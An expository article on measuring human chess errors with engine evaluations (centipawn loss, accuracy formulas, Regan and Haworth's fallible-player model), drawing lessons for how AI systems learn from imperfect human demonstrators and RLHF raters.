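# Measuring Human Error Move by Move in Chess, and What It Teaches About Imperfect Demonstrators and Raters

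## How a chess engine scores a human move

A chess program far stronger than any person can measure human mistakes one move at a time. It scores the position after the player's move and the position after the best move, and the difference is the size of the mistake. Psychologists used chess to study human thinking long before such programs existed. More recently, chess has drawn researchers who study how AI systems learn from people, because the people those systems learn from make mistakes, and chess offers unusually good data on human error.

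AI systems learn from people, who make mistakes. Some systems learn from a demonstrator, a person who performs the task while a computer records the actions. Others learn from a rater, who compares or grades the system's outputs, for instance by picking the better of two chatbot answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes language models on raters' comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that RLHF rests on the assumption that raters express their preferences correctly, and call this assumption flawed. In most tasks, though, nobody can say how far off a given action or judgement was, because that requires knowing the right answer. If right answers were easy to get, there would be little need for raters.

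How much the errors matter depends on what the system does with the data. In imitation learning, engineers train a model to predict or reproduce what demonstrators did, so the model learns their mistakes too. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, estimates demonstrators' goals from their behaviour, so it must account for error from the start. If a chess player leaves her queen where the opponent can take it without losing anything in return, a method that assumes flawless play would have to infer that she wanted to lose it.

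### Ratings

Chess federations and websites give each player a rating, a number they compute from the results of that player's games. The standard system is Elo's. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91, which Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) call an enormous advantage in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. By their rough guide, most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, very strong amateurs are rated 2200 to 2400, and fewer than about five people at any time are rated above 2800.

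The formula uses only the difference between players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. Much of the research draws on Lichess, a free chess site that uses a related system called Glicko-2, and an 1800 there may not match an 1800 on a federation's list.

### Engines and evaluations

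An engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move and a score. Stockfish, which is free and open source, is among the strongest. Its developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points in tests against version 18, which was already stronger than any human, even on old hardware. Nobody can say how much stronger, because a person would have to play the engine long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins before it could be placed on the human scale, as the developers explain in the Stockfish FAQ.

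The engine finds its moves by minimax search. It considers the legal moves in the position, the opponent's replies to each, the replies to those, and so on down to some depth, measured in plies (one ply is one move by one side). It scores the position at the end of each line, with higher numbers better for White and lower numbers better for Black. Then it works back to the current position, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest.

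The starting position has 20 legal moves and later positions usually have more, so even at millions of positions per second a complete search would stall at a depth of 8 or perhaps 10. Stockfish gets much further by discarding branches that look poor, searching doubtful ones less deeply, and following important ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per ply on average. Because it skips so many moves, it sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a complete search would have found at a lower depth.

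A neural network scores the positions at the ends of the lines the engine searches. The score carried back to the current position is the evaluation, which engines report in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of 100 centipawns used to mean roughly an extra pawn. After Stockfish adopted a neural network, scores became less closely tied to material, and the score that corresponded to a 50% chance of winning rose from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022, according to the change note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022). The developers then redefined the scale so that 100 centipawns means a 50% probability of winning when Stockfish plays against itself at a set time limit. Two people who play on from the same position can get quite different results. Scales also differ between engines, and course notes from the University at Buffalo stress that centipawns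 are specific to a given program.

An evaluation is also an estimate, and it can change as the search deepens. The Lichess database stores three analyses of one sample position, which score the same bishop move at 186 centipawns at depth 31, 292 at depth 34 and 311 at depth 36. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) review earlier experiments in which Stockfish, at depth 10, gave different scores to positions that are equivalent by symmetry. Deeper searches made it much more consistent. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) write in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* that in the large majority of positions even the best engines cannot determine the optimal move.

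### Tablebases

When few pieces remain, an engine can look up the proven result of a move in a tablebase instead of estimating it. A tablebase is a complete table of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, including kings and pawns. Programmers build it backwards from checkmates and other known wins. They mark the positions from which a player can force one of those wins, then the positions that lead to these, and continue until every position is marked as a win, draw or loss.

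Anderson and colleagues chose tablebases over engines because an engine may score one move above another even when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-scored move an error. With a tablebase, they could define a blunder exactly, as a move that turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one.

Because of their size, complete tables exist only for positions with up to seven pieces. For eight, Lichess' *Op1*, a blog post of February 2026, describes a partial set that takes up 63 tebibytes. It covers positions in which at least one white and one black pawn block each other's way to promotion. These make up only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games. One such position arose in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts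 needed about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move would have held the draw, which the table now confirms immediately. Full eight-piece tables are not expected soon. A game starts with 32 pieces, so for most moves that people play, an engine's estimate is the best reference available.

### The loss of a single move

Centipawn loss is the evaluation after the engine's best move minus the evaluation after the move played, both from the mover's side. The starting position will do as an example. In one depth-32 search stored in Lichess (2025), *Positions Datasets*, Stockfish's best first move for White is the king's knight to f3, at +36 centipawns. Advancing the king's pawn two squares, to e4, scores +18. Advancing the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares, to g4, scores −97. The losses are therefore

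- knight to f3: 36 − 36 = 0
- pawn to e4: 36 − 18 = 18
- pawn to g4: 36 − (−97) = 133.

Databases usually store evaluations from White's side, so the signs flip for Black's moves. In one annotated Lichess game, the score was −3.55 pawns, very good for Black. Black then moved a rook and the score rose to −1.35, a loss of 220 centipawns for Black.

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) scored moves by language models, not people. They compared the evaluations before and after each move, counted any apparent gain as zero, and capped the loss at 1,000 centipawns. Apparent gains can be noise, because a second search can return a higher score than the first. The cap keeps one very bad move from outweighing all the others. They also give a rough guide to sizes: a loss under 10 centipawns is as good as the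 engine's choice, 10 to 50 is a minor inaccuracy, 50 to 100 is a noticeable mistake, and well over 100 is a blunder. These labels are a convention. Stockfish doesn't produce them, and the websites that add them each set their own thresholds.

Moving the king's pawn to e4, one of the most popular first moves in chess, counts as a minor inaccuracy by this guide. That looks wrong, and deeper searches suggest that it is. At depth 40, e4 is rated best and the knight move loses 10 centipawns. At depth 63, the queen's pawn move is rated best and e4 loses 7. So a loss of 18 centipawns on a single move may only reflect variation between the engine's searches, while a loss of 133 is well outside the variation seen here. To measure a player, researchers usually average over many moves, and some first convert evaluations into chances of winning.

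### A formula for imperfect choice

A loss gives the size of a mistake, but not how likely a person was to make it. For that, most work on learning from people relies on one formula, the softmax choice model. Let u(a) be the value of option a. The probability that a person picks a is

P(a) = exp(b·u(a)) / Σ exp(b·u(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number b is the rationality parameter. At b = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever its value, and as b grows the choice settles on the best one. The table applies the formula to the three first moves above, as if they were the only ones available, with u equal to the evaluation in pawns.

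| First move | Loss (centipawns) | P at b = 0.5 | P at b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f3 | 0 | 41.2% | 71.0% |
| Pawn to e4 | 18 | 37.6% | 28.9% |
| Pawn to g4 | 133 | 21.2% | 0.1% |

At the low value, the player picks the bad pawn move about one time in five. At the high value, she almost never picks it, but she still chooses the king's pawn more than a quarter of the time because that move loses only 18 centipawns.

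With two options, the formula reduces to a logistic function of the difference between their values. RLHF uses this function to model which of two answers a rater will prefer. Elo's formula is the same function, with ratings in place of values and b fixed at about 0.0058 per rating point.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the model in 1959 to describe human choice. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from a short list of axioms. The central axiom is that the odds between two options must not depend on the other options available. If the queen's pawn move, which loses 7 centipawns, is added to the table, the knight move's probability at b = 5 falls from 71% to 47%, but it remains about two and a half times as likely as the king's pawn move. Pitis notes that the assumption fails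 when options resemble one another. For example, a player might be evenly torn between castling and attacking. If two equally good pawn moves would start the same attack, the formula gives castling a probability of one third instead of one half, even though she is still choosing between the same two plans.

The second simplification, which is more serious for chess, is that the chance of a mistake depends only on b and on how much the move lowers the engine's score. A move that drops a rook in plain sight and a move that drops a rook six moves later, through a sequence few people would see, get the same probability if the engine scores them alike. Horter and colleagues observe that RLHF also typically treats b as one constant for all raters and all comparisons, which amounts to assuming that errors are uniform noise and never a systematic bias. The robotics paper *Robots That Know What to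 Ask* (2026) describes a similar habit in reward inference, where standard methods treat all demonstrations as equally informative. In chess, this would mean using the same b for a beginner with three seconds left and a grandmaster with an hour. The model also doesn't account for improvement with practice, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds a separate assumption that the person's estimates of value approach the truth over time.

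### What chess supplies and what it lacks

Chess makes it possible to check such assumptions because the rules fix the goal and ratings measure skill. Lichess had published 7.95 billion rated games by the end of June 2026, with clock times to the second since April 2017. About 6% of the games, nearly half a billion, include Stockfish scores. Although the engine's scores fluctuate, it plays far better than the people it scores.

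In the softmax formula, b and u appear only as a product, so doubling every value of u and halving b leaves every probability unchanged. This means nobody can tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences by their choices alone. In chess, the engine's scores provide an estimate of u, which lets researchers estimate b from the recorded moves. In reward inference, u is unknown, and researchers usually have to assume something about b to infer u.

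Chess is an imperfect stand-in for human values, first of all because its goal is nearly settled. There are exceptions, since a player may be content with a draw or may set a trap that a perfect opponent would refute. With values, there may be no common goal to measure against. If two raters disagree about whether an answer is too blunt, each may be accurately reporting what they want, in which case neither has made a mistake. People trust a chess engine because it wins games, but no comparable contest would show that one set of values is better than another.

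The options are also clearer in chess. White has 20 legal first moves, and anyone can list them. Someone who guides a robot's arm chooses among countless possible motions, and the researcher has to guess which ones the person considered. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of human feedback as approximately rational choices from a set, counts this as a separate risk because a wrong guess about the set can lead to a wrong inference about the goal.

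## Average loss per move as a measure of skill

The simplest way to judge a player from single moves is to average the losses, although in chess this average depends on a good deal besides skill. A player who loses an average of 10 centipawns per move should be stronger than one who loses 20, and the comparison can be made even if the two have never played each other. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) still uses centipawn loss to measure individual moves and calls it widely used. Average error is also the obvious way to assess a demonstrator or a rater.

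### Ranking the world champions

In 2006, the computer scientists Guid and Bratko used average loss to compare fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz, the first, to Vladimir Kramnik, and ask who was the best chess player of all time. In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, they used the engine Crafty to analyse 1,397 games from title matches, with over 37,000 positions.

They used Crafty's evaluations to calculate the loss of each move by a champion. Crafty searched to a depth of 12 plies, or 13 in the endgame, and then followed forcing moves until the position was quiet. Because they fixed the depth rather than the time, complicated positions got more computation. The analysis took more than ten days on 36 machines.

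Guid and Bratko left out the first eleven moves of each game, since engines of the time judged openings poorly and later champions could draw on far more opening theory. They also dropped moves where Crafty scored both its own choice and the champion's at more than two pawns in either side's favour. A player who is winning easily may prefer a safe move to the best one, and one who is losing may try a worse move, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. They thought it wrong to penalise either choice.

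José Raúl Capablanca, the third champion, came first and Steinitz came last by a wide margin. But Capablanca was famous for simple positions, where there is less to get wrong, so Guid and Bratko also built a measure of complexity. They recorded the move Crafty ranked best at every depth from 2 to 12. Whenever that move changed from one depth to the next, they added the gap between the best and second-best moves at the new depth to the position's score. A position therefore scores high if deeper search keeps finding clearly better moves, but low if the engine only switches between moves of about equal value.

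The champions' average error rose with complexity. Guid and Bratko therefore sorted each champion's moves into narrow bands of complexity, found the average error in each band, and calculated what each champion's overall average would be if all of them had faced the same mix of bands. The table gives the results for seven of the fourteen champions.

| Champion | Average loss (centipawns) | Average complexity | Loss at equal complexity (centipawns) |
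|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 10.1 | 0.28 | 11.1 |
| Kramnik | 10.6 | 0.32 | 10.5 |
| Karpov | 12.8 | 0.31 | 12.9 |
| Kasparov | 12.9 | 0.32 | 13.0 |
| Fischer | 13.8 | 0.38 | 13.7 |
| Tal | 14.9 | 0.40 | 14.6 |
| Steinitz | 23.0 | 0.41 | 22.2 |

Adjusting for the complexity of positions puts Kramnik ahead of Capablanca and otherwise changes little. Steinitz faced the most complex positions, but the adjustment lowers his average loss by less than one centipawn.

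As a check, Guid and Bratko compared the two players' average errors within each game and found that the difference correlated strongly with the result (a rank correlation of 0.89). This is good evidence that average error identifies the better player in a given game. It is weaker evidence for comparisons across eras, because two opponents face similar positions, while Steinitz and Kramnik did not.

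### Was the engine too weak?

Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than several of the champions it was scoring. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method only measured which champion played most like Crafty. His example was a bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001, which Riis called crushing and possibly the only winning move. At depth 12, Crafty scored it more than two pawns below its own choice and did not rank it among its twenty best moves. Riis also objected that when several moves all keep a draw, an engine, however strong, has no objective ground for preferring the one that sets a human opponent the most problems.

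Guid and Bratko answered the complaint about strength with a small calculation. Suppose each position has one best move and n inferior ones, a player finds the best move with probability p, and the engine finds it with probability q. Suppose also that both err independently, choosing among the inferior moves at random. The engine then agrees with the player at a rate of

p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q)/n.

With n = 10 and an engine that is right only 70% of the time, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get estimates of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%, respectively. These estimates are far too low, but they are in the correct order, and matching the engine's accuracy does not raise the third player's estimate.

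The calculation holds as long as the engine's errors are independent, but Riis disputes that they are. If the best player's moves are deeper than other people's, the engine will miss more of them. If it recognises 60% of the first player's best moves but still 70% of the second's, the estimates become 54.4% and 56.6%, and the order reverses. So a weak judge can rank stronger players if it misjudges them equally often, but may fail otherwise. By analogy, the same condition would apply to a rater comparing answers from AI systems that know more than she does.

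One can use other engines to test whether Crafty's mistakes fell evenly. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2011) first varied Crafty's own depth from 2 to 12 plies on 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. They then used three stronger engines. At every depth, Capablanca ranked first, followed by a control group of the other champions, then Max Euwe, then Steinitz.

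When they repeated the full ranking with Rybka 3, one of the strongest engines at the time, most of the order stayed the same, but Kasparov moved ahead of Karpov, and Fischer did significantly better than he had with Crafty. Riis seems to have been partly right about individual players but wrong about the ranking as a whole. Large gaps between players persist across engines, but Crafty's gap between Karpov and Kasparov was less than a fifth of a centipawn, which was too small to be meaningful.

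The size of the averages doesn't carry over from one engine to another either. In one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca, ten programs searching to 12 plies returned evaluations from −0.35 to +0.20 pawns. Guid and Bratko argued in 2006 that such small errors cancel out over thousands of positions, but they do so only partly, because the engine compares each move with whichever move it scores highest, so noise in its evaluations tends to push the measured loss up. If the noise affects all players about equally, their ranking stays the same but their averages come out too high. Kasparov's average of 12.9 centipawns measures how far his moves fell short of Crafty's preferred moves in Crafty's own 12-ply evaluations, and it doesn't mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves.

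### The same loss at different scores

Losing 100 centipawns can turn a draw into a defeat in a level position, but it changes almost nothing for a player who is already ten pawns ahead. Guid and Bratko handled this with their cutoff at two pawns, which is crude because a loss counts in full on one side of the cutoff and not at all on the other.

A smoother method converts evaluations into chances of winning before subtracting. Lichess uses the formula

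Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c)) − 1),

where c is the evaluation in centipawns from the player's side. This is the logistic function again, stretched to run from 0 to 100. The win-probability loss of a move is the Win% before it minus the Win% after it. Lichess then turns this loss, L, into an accuracy score for the move:

Accuracy% = 103.1668 · exp(−0.04354 · L) − 3.1669.

A move that loses nothing scores 100, and as the loss grows, the score falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The table shows three moves that each lose 100 centipawns.

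| Evaluation before and after | Win% before and after | Loss (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −100 | 50.0 to 40.9 | 9.1 | 66% |
| +300 to +200 | 75.1 to 67.6 | 7.5 | 71% |
| +1000 to +900 | 97.5 to 96.5 | 1.1 | 95% |

Lichess uses the same kind of conversion to label errors. The source code quoted in a forum thread, *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, sets the cutoffs at a drop of 0.1 for an inaccuracy, 0.2 for a mistake and 0.3 for a blunder. The code measures winning chances from −1 to +1, twice the width of a 0 to 1 scale, so these cutoffs equal 5, 10 and 15 points of Win%. From a level position, with the current constant, they correspond to losses of about 55, 110 and 168 centipawns. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which evaluates chess commentary written by language models, incorrectly gives the cutoffs as 10, 20 and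 30 points of Win%. The first row of the table is therefore an inaccuracy on Lichess but a good move under that paper's cutoffs. Anyone who trains or tests a model on "blunders" needs to check which scale produced the labels.

The right conversion also depends on the players' ratings. Lichess fitted its curve to games between players rated 2300 on its site, and its formula gives an expected score of 59% for an advantage of +100 centipawns, or one pawn. In *Sliding-Scale Problems*, Regan (2018) found that in games between players rated about 2000, an extra pawn was worth as much as 150 rating points, or an expected score of about 70%. Some of that gap may come from differences between engine scales and time limits, but Regan also found that the curve gets steeper as ratings rise, because stronger players win more often from the same advantage. Choosing the curve by the player's rating is awkward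 if the aim is to measure the player's strength in the first place.

The choice of unit doesn't seem to affect which world champions rank as the least accurate. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, added up the expected points lost in each game, using Stockfish's evaluations and the results of engines playing themselves. In world championship games, Viswanathan Anand lost 0.40 points per game and Magnus Carlsen 0.41. Euwe lost 1.13 and Steinitz 1.30, making them the two least accurate champions, as they had been in the analysis with Crafty.

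### Ahead and behind

Even among fairly balanced positions, average loss changes with the score. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, ran Rybka 3 over more than 150,000 high-level games and plotted average loss against the evaluation before the move. Average loss grew steadily as the advantage increased from zero, although they had expected players to become careless only once the advantage passed a pawn or so. Average loss was also significantly higher for players who were behind than for those ahead by the same amount.

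They dealt with both patterns by rescaling. An evaluation that is x pawns away from zero, in either direction, counts as ln(1 + x), so each extra centipawn matters less the further the game is from level. For the loss of one pawn, this gives

- from +2 to +1: ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41
- from 0 to −1: ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69
- from −2 to −3: ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29.

When the player who is behind makes an error, the evaluation moves further from zero, where the scale is more compressed, so the same raw loss counts for less. The scale also narrows the gap between very large errors. From an even position, a five-pawn blunder counts 1.6 times as much as a two-pawn blunder, not 2.5 times, which makes sense if either blunder loses the game. The rescaled averages were nearly level in every kind of event that Regan and Haworth tried, including blitz. They used the rescaled losses in their statistical model of a fallible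 player.

Why people lose more per move when behind is less clear. Regan and Haworth speculate that people perceive differences in value relative to the overall advantage, as they might with prices. *Ailed* (2026), which includes an analysis of 7,748 Lichess games by players rated 950 to 1250, instead attributes the larger losses to the positions. The side with a large advantage has more moves of similar quality to choose from, while the side that is behind has a harder task.

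Strittmatter and colleagues separated the effect of the player from the effect of the position by having an engine of roughly human strength choose a move in every position their professionals had faced. They then scored both moves with a much stronger engine. Where the professionals departed from the human-strength engine's choices, they played worse than it when ahead and better when behind. So at least for professionals, a higher average loss in bad positions doesn't show that they play those positions badly.

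### The jump at zero

*A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (Regan, 2016) examined 1.15 million positions from games between evenly matched players, rated from 1050 to above 2800, and defined a blunder as a move that lowers the evaluation by at least 1.50 pawns. Players whom the engine put a tiny fraction of a pawn ahead blundered less than half as often as players whom it put a tiny fraction behind. Players rated 2600 and above blundered six times as often when slightly behind as when slightly ahead. The pattern appeared with both Stockfish 7 and Komodo 9.3.

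No player can feel a difference of one or two centipawns, so psychology seems unlikely to produce such a jump. Regan suggests that the engines produce it. In many complicated positions, both sides must repeat moves because whoever deviates will lose something, and the engine scores these positions at exactly 0.00. If a player at +0.01 makes a mistake, the opponent's best reply may well lead into one of these repetitions. The engine then records a loss of one centipawn for what may have been a serious misjudgement. A player at 0.00 or below has no such protection, so the engine records a similar mistake at its full size.

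The jump was largest when the engines searched deepest. This fits the explanation, because the human moves were the same at every depth. Regan's only direct evidence is spot checks, but he made a testable prediction that games without repetition, or with very few draws, should show no jump. If he is right, a model trained to reproduce human error rates from engine scores would learn a sharp change at zero that comes more from the engine than from people.

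### Easy and hard positions

A more basic problem with averages is that players face different positions. Suppose Anna is better than Ben in both quiet and sharp positions, but she likes complications and he avoids them.

| | Loss in quiet positions | Loss in sharp positions | Share of sharp positions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 40 | 80% | 33 |
| Ben | 10 | 60 | 20% | 20 |

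If both had met equal numbers of quiet and sharp positions, Anna would average a loss of 22.5 and Ben 35, yet their actual averages make Ben look much stronger. Guid and Bratko's adjustment for complexity makes the same correction more finely, using many bands instead of two. The adjustment is only as good as its measure of complexity, which is based on how an engine's choice of best move changes during its search. Guid and Bratko suggested a psychological study to find out how well this measure matches what people find difficult.

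The difficulty also depends on the opponent. Lichess warns that a very high accuracy score may only mean that the other player blundered early. But stronger players put their opponents under more pressure, which leads to complicated positions and mistakes on both sides.

Easy moves can also lower the average. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) points out that a player can improve her average by dragging out a drawn game, and uses total loss instead. This removes the incentive but still doesn't account for difficulty. The blog post *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* shows how large the effect can be even without manipulation. In a 2026 game between Matthias Blübaum and Javokhir Sindarov, a long, equal ending followed the contested part of the game. The post's own measure, which ranks a game against classical games by players rated over 2500, put White's play at the 70th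 percentile. When the moves from move 33 onwards were excluded, White's play fell to the 22nd percentile.

Lichess's accuracy score for the same game fell only from 95.5 to 92.8. The score for a whole game is the average of two means. One gives more weight to stretches where the winning chances swing, and the other, a harmonic mean, gives more weight to the worst moves. Lichess says it tuned the calculation to match what players expect accuracy to feel like. That is reasonable for a website, but it makes the score a poor scientific measure of skill.

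The same problem arises when raters judge material of different difficulty. A rater who checks simple arithmetic will usually judge correctly more often than one who checks proofs, even if the second is more skilled.

### Comparing players under different conditions

Average loss is more reliable for testing whether the same people play worse under some condition. A bias from a player's style or from the engine then affects both sides of the comparison, and researchers can adjust for differences in the positions.

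When the pandemic moved professional tournaments online, the economists Künn, Seel and Zegners (2022) used average loss per move in *Cognitive Performance in Remote Work* to compare how players performed online and face to face. As Ismail describes the study, they left out the first 15 moves, which top players prepare in advance. They also controlled for the evaluation before the move, the player's rating, the time left and the complexity of the position. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was significantly higher online. All seven players who had competed in both settings made larger errors online, according to ChessTech's *Our Great Idea*. The effect shrank over time, so players may have been adapting to the new setting.

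*Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making* (Künn, Palacios and Pestel, 2023) combined engine scores with measurements of fine particles in the air at tournament venues. In an earlier version of the paper, a rise of 10 micrograms per cubic metre increased the probability of an erroneous move by 26.3%, and the effect grew as players ran short of time.

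## Regan and Haworth's statistical model of a fallible player

Average loss ignores how many good alternatives a player had in each position. In 2011, Regan and Haworth published a model that takes the evaluation of every legal move and returns the probability that the player chooses each one. If one move is clearly best, most people should find it. If five moves are almost equally good, each should have a probability of around 20%. The model describes a player with two numbers and uses no information about chess apart from the evaluations.

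### From losses to probabilities

The model starts by giving each move a loss dᵢ, the gap between its evaluation and the best move's after the logarithmic rescaling described earlier. From a level position, d = 0.1 corresponds to a loss of about 11 centipawns and d = 0.5 to a loss of 65. It then turns each loss into a weight,

yᵢ = exp(−(dᵢ/s)^c).

The best move has a weight of 1, and a move's weight falls towards 0 as its loss grows. Regan and Haworth call s the sensitivity and c the consistency. A move whose loss equals s has a weight of 0.37, so a player with a small s reacts to small differences between moves. For losses larger than s, a higher c makes the weight fall faster, so the player makes fewer large errors.

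The simplest way to get probabilities would be to divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. Regan and Haworth instead made each probability a power of p₀, the probability of the best move:

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), with all the probabilities summing to 1.

In general no formula gives p₀ directly, so a computer searches for the value that makes the sum equal 1.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, with scaled losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. For players rated 2700, Regan and Haworth found s = 0.078 and c = 0.503. The exponents 1/yᵢ are then 1, 3.11 and 12.76, and the probabilities sum to 1 when p₀ = 0.684. For players rated 1600, they found s = 0.165 and c = 0.431, which gives exponents of 1, 2.24 and 5.02 and p₀ = 0.601. The table also shows a softmax choice model for each rating, with its rationality parameter set so that the odds between the best move and the move that loses 0.1 are the same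 as in Regan and Haworth's model.

| Scaled loss | 2700, power model | 1600, power model | 2700, softmax | 1600, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| 0.1 | 30.8% | 32.0% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

In the power model, both players choose the small error about equally often. The weaker player finds the best move eight percentage points less often, and nearly all of that difference is due to large errors, which he makes ten times as often as the stronger player. In the softmax model, he makes them only twice as often. Lowering the rationality parameter enough to raise the 1600 player's large errors to 7.8% would also raise his small errors to 37%.

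Adding an option also affects the models differently. If the position had a second move as good as the best, the power model would give the 2700 player a 46% chance of playing each of them, and the chance of the small error would fall from 31% to 9%. Softmax keeps the odds between any two moves fixed, so the chance of the small error would fall only to 18%.

### Why softmax fits chess moves badly

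Regan and Haworth reported only that the power formula gave better results than simple normalisation. Regan showed how much better in a 2018 post, *London Calling*, using 10,289 moves from the London tournament of 1883. He fitted a one-parameter softmax model to match how often the players chose Stockfish's first move (47.3%). The fitted model projected an average loss of 14.5 centipawns per move, about half of the 27.0 the players actually lost.

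Regan next added the consistency parameter c while still dividing each weight by the sum. With two parameters, he could match both the rate of best moves and the average loss. But this version projected a 10.9% share for the second-best move, when the actual share was 16.9%. The power formula projected 17.4% and was also close for most of the lower-ranked moves, although he had not fitted it to any of them.

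Regan's softmax results use unscaled losses and his power results use scaled ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But he writes that no change to the fitting method or the measure of value fixed the softmax version. The failure of softmax on such well-measured choices is a reason to check it in reward inference and RLHF too, though it doesn't show that raters' errors have the same shape as chess players'.

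The power formula projects too many very large errors. At London, it projected 69 errors of at least 400 centipawns, but the players made 35. Regan traces the problem to positions with one obvious move. Suppose a player must recapture a piece and each of the 30 other legal moves has a scaled loss of 1.5, or about 3.5 pawns from a level position. With the parameters for a 2700-rated player, the formula gives the recapture a probability of 93%, so it predicts that one of the best players in the world would miss it 7% of the time.

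### Fitting the model

Parameters like these are usually estimated by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded moves most probable. When Regan and Haworth tried it, the projections of average error and of agreement with the engine were far from accurate. They don't explain why, but it is possibly because maximum likelihood gives blunders so much weight. It minimizes the sum of ln(1/pᵢ) over the moves played, and in this model that term is 1/yᵢ times as large for an inferior move as for the best one. At the 2700 parameters, a scaled loss of 1.5 has 1/yᵢ = 83, so one such blunder counts as much as 83 best moves in the same position. A handful of blunders could therefore pull s and c away from the values that describe ordinary play. The one-parameter softmax avoids this problem for average loss, because its maximum-likelihood fit always reproduces the average loss in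 the data exactly.

Regan and Haworth settled on fitting s and c to the whole distribution of choices. For each position, they laid the model's probabilities end to end on a scale from 0 to 1, starting with the best move, giving each move an interval. If the model is right, 30% of the moves played should fall below 0.30, half below 0.50, and so on. A move whose interval straddles one of these marks counts partly on each side. They chose the s and c that brought the predicted and actual fractions closest across marks spaced 0.05 apart.

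The data came from more than 6,000 tournament games in three periods between 1976 and 2009. In each game, both players had ratings near the same multiple of 100. The chess engine Rybka 3 scored up to 50 moves in every position at depth 13, which took six to eight hours per game on one processor core. Regan and Haworth skipped the first eight moves, repetitions, and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. They estimated that the engine's rating at this depth was 2650 to 2700, no higher than the ratings of the best players in the data.

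The table gives some of the results for 2006–2009. The projections use slightly smoothed values of s and c.

| Rating | s | c | Agreement with engine's first choice: projected / actual | Average scaled error: projected / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | .078 | .503 | 56.2% / 56.3% | .056 / .056 |
| 2400 | .098 | .483 | 52.3% / 51.8% | .072 / .074 |
| 2000 | .139 | .454 | 46.9% / 46.1% | .110 / .115 |
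| 1600 | .165 | .431 | 44.0% / 42.9% | .133 / .137 |

Agreement with the engine rises surprisingly little with rating. By Elo's formula, a 2700 player should score 99.8% against a 1600 player, yet he plays the engine's first choice only 13 percentage points more often. His average scaled error is less than half as large. At almost every rating, the simulated players do slightly better than the real ones on both measures. The close match shows that Regan and Haworth's model can describe these games, but it is weaker evidence that the model would predict new ones, because they fitted it to the same games.

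Regan and Haworth also used the fits to check whether ratings had inflated, and concluded that there had been little or no inflation. Inflation would mean that players with a given rating had become weaker over time, so s would have risen. For players rated 2400, the smoothed s was 0.103 in 1976–1979, 0.103 in 1991–1994 and 0.100 in 2006–2009. For players rated 2600, it was 0.087, 0.087 and 0.089 in the same periods.

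### Ratings from moves alone

Since s and c vary with rating, one can also estimate a player's rating from their moves. Di Fatta, Haworth and Regan had already done something similar in 2009, in *Skill Rating by Bayesian Inference*, with a single skill parameter and simple normalisation. They started with every value of the parameter equally likely and updated the probabilities after each move with Bayes' rule. The estimated skill rose at every step from players rated 2100 to those rated 2700. In games between players rated about 2400, winners had higher estimates than losers on average, a difference that could not be seen in their ratings before the game.

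Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, turned the two-parameter model into a rating. They fit s and c to a player's moves, then calculate the average scaled error, e, that a simulated player with those values would make in a fixed set of positions from world championship events. The rating is

3571 − 15413 · e.

The values fitted to 2700 players give e = 0.0572 and a rating of 2689. (The paper prints the exponent in the power formula with the wrong sign, which would make worse moves more likely. Its values of s and c match the original formula.)

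Using the same positions for everyone addresses the previous section's problem with Anna and Ben. Anna would no longer look weak just because she prefers sharp games, as long as the s and c estimated from those games also describe how she would play in quiet ones.

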